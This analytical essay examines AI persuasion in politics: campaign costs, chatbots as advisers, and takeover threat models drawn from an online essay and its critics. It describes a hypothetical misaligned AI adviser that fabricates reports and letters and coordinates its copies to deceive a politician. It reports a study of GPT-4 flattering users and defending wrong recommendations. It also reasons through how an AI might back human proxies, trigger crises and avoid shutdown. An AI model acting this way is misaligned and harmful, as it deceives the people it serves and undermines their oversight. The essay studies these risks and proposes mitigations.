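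Simon is cautious because a campaign still has to pay to reach each voter, even though conversations with AI cost very little, and this also applies to future systems. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, an AI campaign spends $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The same budget would therefore persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than one might expect from the price of a chatbot conversation.

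### What would change with a more capable system

Attention is probably the most important cause of the gap between laboratory results and persuasion in the world. People in experiments have agreed to read long messages, and Tadepalli suspects that those who volunteer do not hold their views very strongly. Participants also have no particular reason to distrust the AI. If attention is the main limit, greater persuasive skill will achieve little for anyone who has to interrupt people to reach them.

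Greater persuasive skill would achieve much more in a system that people seek out than in one that has to contact them first. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans asked chatbots about the 2026 elections, and that the chatbots sometimes got facts wrong or recommended candidates. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* gives one firm's estimate of 650,000 political questions a week. That is more than twenty times the number of conversations Vector Political had managed by July, and people asked these questions without being texted first.

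Another cause is that opponents respond. In most experiments nobody argues for the other side, but in a campaign both sides can use the same AI. If each side's system moves voters five points in opposite directions, the result does not change, even though both systems work very well. On this explanation, a more capable system would make little difference if everyone could use it, but could make a large difference if only one side had it. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thinks AI might spread power more evenly, because more people could compete for it. However, rival AI cannot explain why the midterm advertisements failed, since nearly all of them came from one party.

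Rules and the risk of embarrassment also limit how campaigns use AI to talk to voters. OpenAI restricts the use of its models for political campaigning. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, told NPR that voters could lead a chatbot to say horrific things in the candidate's voice. A more capable system would be less likely to embarrass its owner, and one acting on its own might ignore the rules, so these obstacles could disappear fairly suddenly. But even a very capable system could not simply start a conversation with a president, because staff decide who gets to speak to the president.

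### The adviser who is nearly always right

An AI that already works for the president does not have this problem. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues against picturing AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. It imagines a busy politician whose most capable adviser is an AI. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI's goal is to make her believe, falsely, that a human adviser she has known for years is secretly undermining her.

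The AI tells her this in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work this week. A think tank publishes a report saying that his foreign policy advice has often been wrong, and voters write to demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. She doesn't know that the AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When she asks for the evidence on his side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments available.

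A human schemer could do any one of these things, but the AI can do all of them at once, because copies of it also work for her staff, the think tank and the voters. According to the essay, the copies could coordinate through shared documents even without shared memory. The politician then hears the same story from half a dozen sources and treats their agreement as strong evidence, although the same AI is behind all of them.

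El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue that generative AI creates a new kind of persuasion risk because people can talk with it repeatedly and at length. An assistant that has handled a politician's email for years would have data on which kinds of evidence convince her and whom she already half distrusts. Most experiments use short conversations, so they provide very little evidence about persuasion over such long periods.

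Her trust in the AI is reasonable, which makes the deception hard to prevent. Suppose she checks one in twenty of the things it tells her. A single lie has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, but if the AI lies twenty times, the chance that she catches none of the lies is only about 36%. An AI that nearly always tells her the truth can therefore tell an occasional important lie with little risk of being caught. She would be safer if she saved her checks for advice to do something hard to reverse, such as dismissing a colleague, but she is busy and this advice looks much like the rest.

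The essay predicts that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but probably could not convince them that one plus one is three. It assumes AI systems that outperform humans at every job people can do remotely, and that want to deceive. Officials are starting to rely on much weaker systems. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and said that leading models would soon be on every classified network in the department.

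### Questioning the adviser

If the politician asks her AI to justify what it says, she might become more likely to believe it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 of their prompts, about 60 each, and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

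When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics, such as stressing its credibility, repeating its reasoning and talking about what "we" should do. It sometimes defended wrong recommendations.

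GPT-4 presumably had no goal in doing this, and the researchers think the behaviour came from training it to be engaging. An experienced salesperson would also recognise every tactic, and classifying tactics does not measure how often they work. The study nevertheless shows a weakness in the most natural way to check an adviser, which is to ask it to defend its answer. If an AI can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, the listener cannot use fluency to tell them apart. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having a separate AI criticise the first one's work.

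### Leaders already have biased advisers

One critic of the essay pointed out that leaders have always taken advice from people with their own motives. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats their field deals with, and some let their politics affect their advice. Politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. This causes real problems, but it has not allowed experts to take over democracies. The critic expected AI advisers to have roughly the same influence, unless doing nothing would be catastrophic and events had become too strange for leaders to follow even with help from rival advisers.

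The essay's author replied that human advisers have been fairly harmless because they could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and because leaders still did most of the thinking about whether the advice was true and what the adviser wanted. An AI that summarises every document and conversation would do part of that thinking for them and choose which objections they saw. The critic accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such a capable AI, but thought it odd to call this persuasion when it depends so little on how persuasive the AI is.

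The critic seems right about present systems, whose advice a minister's staff can still check, but the author's reply becomes stronger as the advice gets harder to understand. Mathematicians who cannot understand an AI's proof can have a program check every step, but no such program exists for foreign policy. A leader who could no longer judge the advice would have to either accept it or ignore the most capable adviser available, and rivals who accepted their own AIs' advice might do better. The AI could then get the leader to do things that no human adviser could, just by recommending them, even without superhuman skill at changing minds.

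Rival AIs could make leaders less dependent on any single one. This works only if at least one of them wants to expose the others' lies and can detect them. Even then, a politician who watched two trusted AIs accuse each other might pick a favourite, stop trusting both or decide that one had made an innocent mistake. The essay suggests placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can check each other, and not giving a large shared memory to copies of the same AI working across a government. The second proposal looks particularly useful because the copies would find it harder to keep their stories consistent.

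### Lenin, Hitler and Rasputin

Grigori Rasputin is perhaps the best-known adviser to gain this kind of hold over a ruler. He was a Siberian peasant with no official position, but the Russian empress Alexandra believed he could ease her son's haemophilia, which doctors could not treat. By 1916 he was influencing the choice of government ministers, although historians disagree about how much. He needed to convince only one desperate family. His success also made him enemies, and a group of aristocrats murdered him that December.

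Dictators such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, whom *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects a superintelligence to match, were far more powerful. Even they had to work with other powerful people, but the essay argues that they had enough control for an AI's purposes. They could order their countries to build whatever they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. Modern surveillance would also make it easier for a future dictator to check whether people were obeying.

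It is hard to tell how much of Hitler's power came from persuasion. His party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. He was already a practised speaker in 1928, and his basic message changed little, but about six million Germans had lost their jobs by 1932. Even then, most voters chose other parties. He became chancellor because conservative politicians talked President Hindenburg into appointing him, and he then used violence and emergency laws as well as speeches to strengthen his hold on power.

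In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months, and Lenin had nothing to do with it. His persuasion mattered more in October, when he urged his party's reluctant leaders to prepare an armed uprising and they voted ten to two in favour. He needed to convince only a small committee, when the government was too weak to resist. An AI could probably persuade a committee as well as Lenin did, but it would have to wait for a similar opportunity or create one.

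The essay argues that skill mattered as well as luck. Few people plan to take over a country, yet Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years in advance. If such people are much more common among dictators than in the general population, this suggests that planning helps, but not that it usually works. If one person in ten million becomes a dictator, and ambition and cunning make this a thousand times more likely, an ambitious and cunning person would still have only a one in 10,000 chance.

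### Backing many people at once

Backing many such people, as the essay proposes, would improve these odds. If each of 100 human proxies had an independent 1% chance of taking power, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed.

Their chances would not be independent, however. Suppose that a country has a 20% chance of a serious crisis, and that each proxy has a 5% chance of taking power in a crisis but no chance otherwise. Each still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is just under 20%. Adding another thousand would hardly change this, because without a crisis they would all fail. The AI would do better to spread its proxies across several countries. With ten countries whose crises were independent, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 89%. The AI could also try to cause a crisis. The essay says Lenin's writings explain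 how to do this.

Finding proxies might be easier than helping them win. The essay acknowledges that religions usually struggle to convert adults and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption. But it cites people who have damaged their lives under the influence of chatbots, and predicts that more capable systems will affect less vulnerable people. It also suggests that an AI could start with the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect good things of AI, especially their own. Anyone who controlled such a company could reach its hundreds of millions of users and influence the code its models write.

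A commenter on the essay imagines a less dramatic case, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable AI that need not be especially intelligent. They would not normally work together, but each of them trusts the AI, so it can pass messages between them and settle their disagreements. They might then improve its capabilities, introduce it to politicians or discredit people who want to restrict it. The commenter thinks five slightly above-average people with different skills could achieve a lot this way. This seems more plausible than a mass movement, because the AI needs very few people and they already want to talk to it.

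An AI would also have to keep control of whoever it helped. Franz von Papen, one of the conservatives who arranged Hitler's appointment, expected to control him and was powerless within months. A new dictator with an army and a secret police might decide he no longer needed the AI and switch it off. Switching it off would be much harder if he relied on it to run the police.
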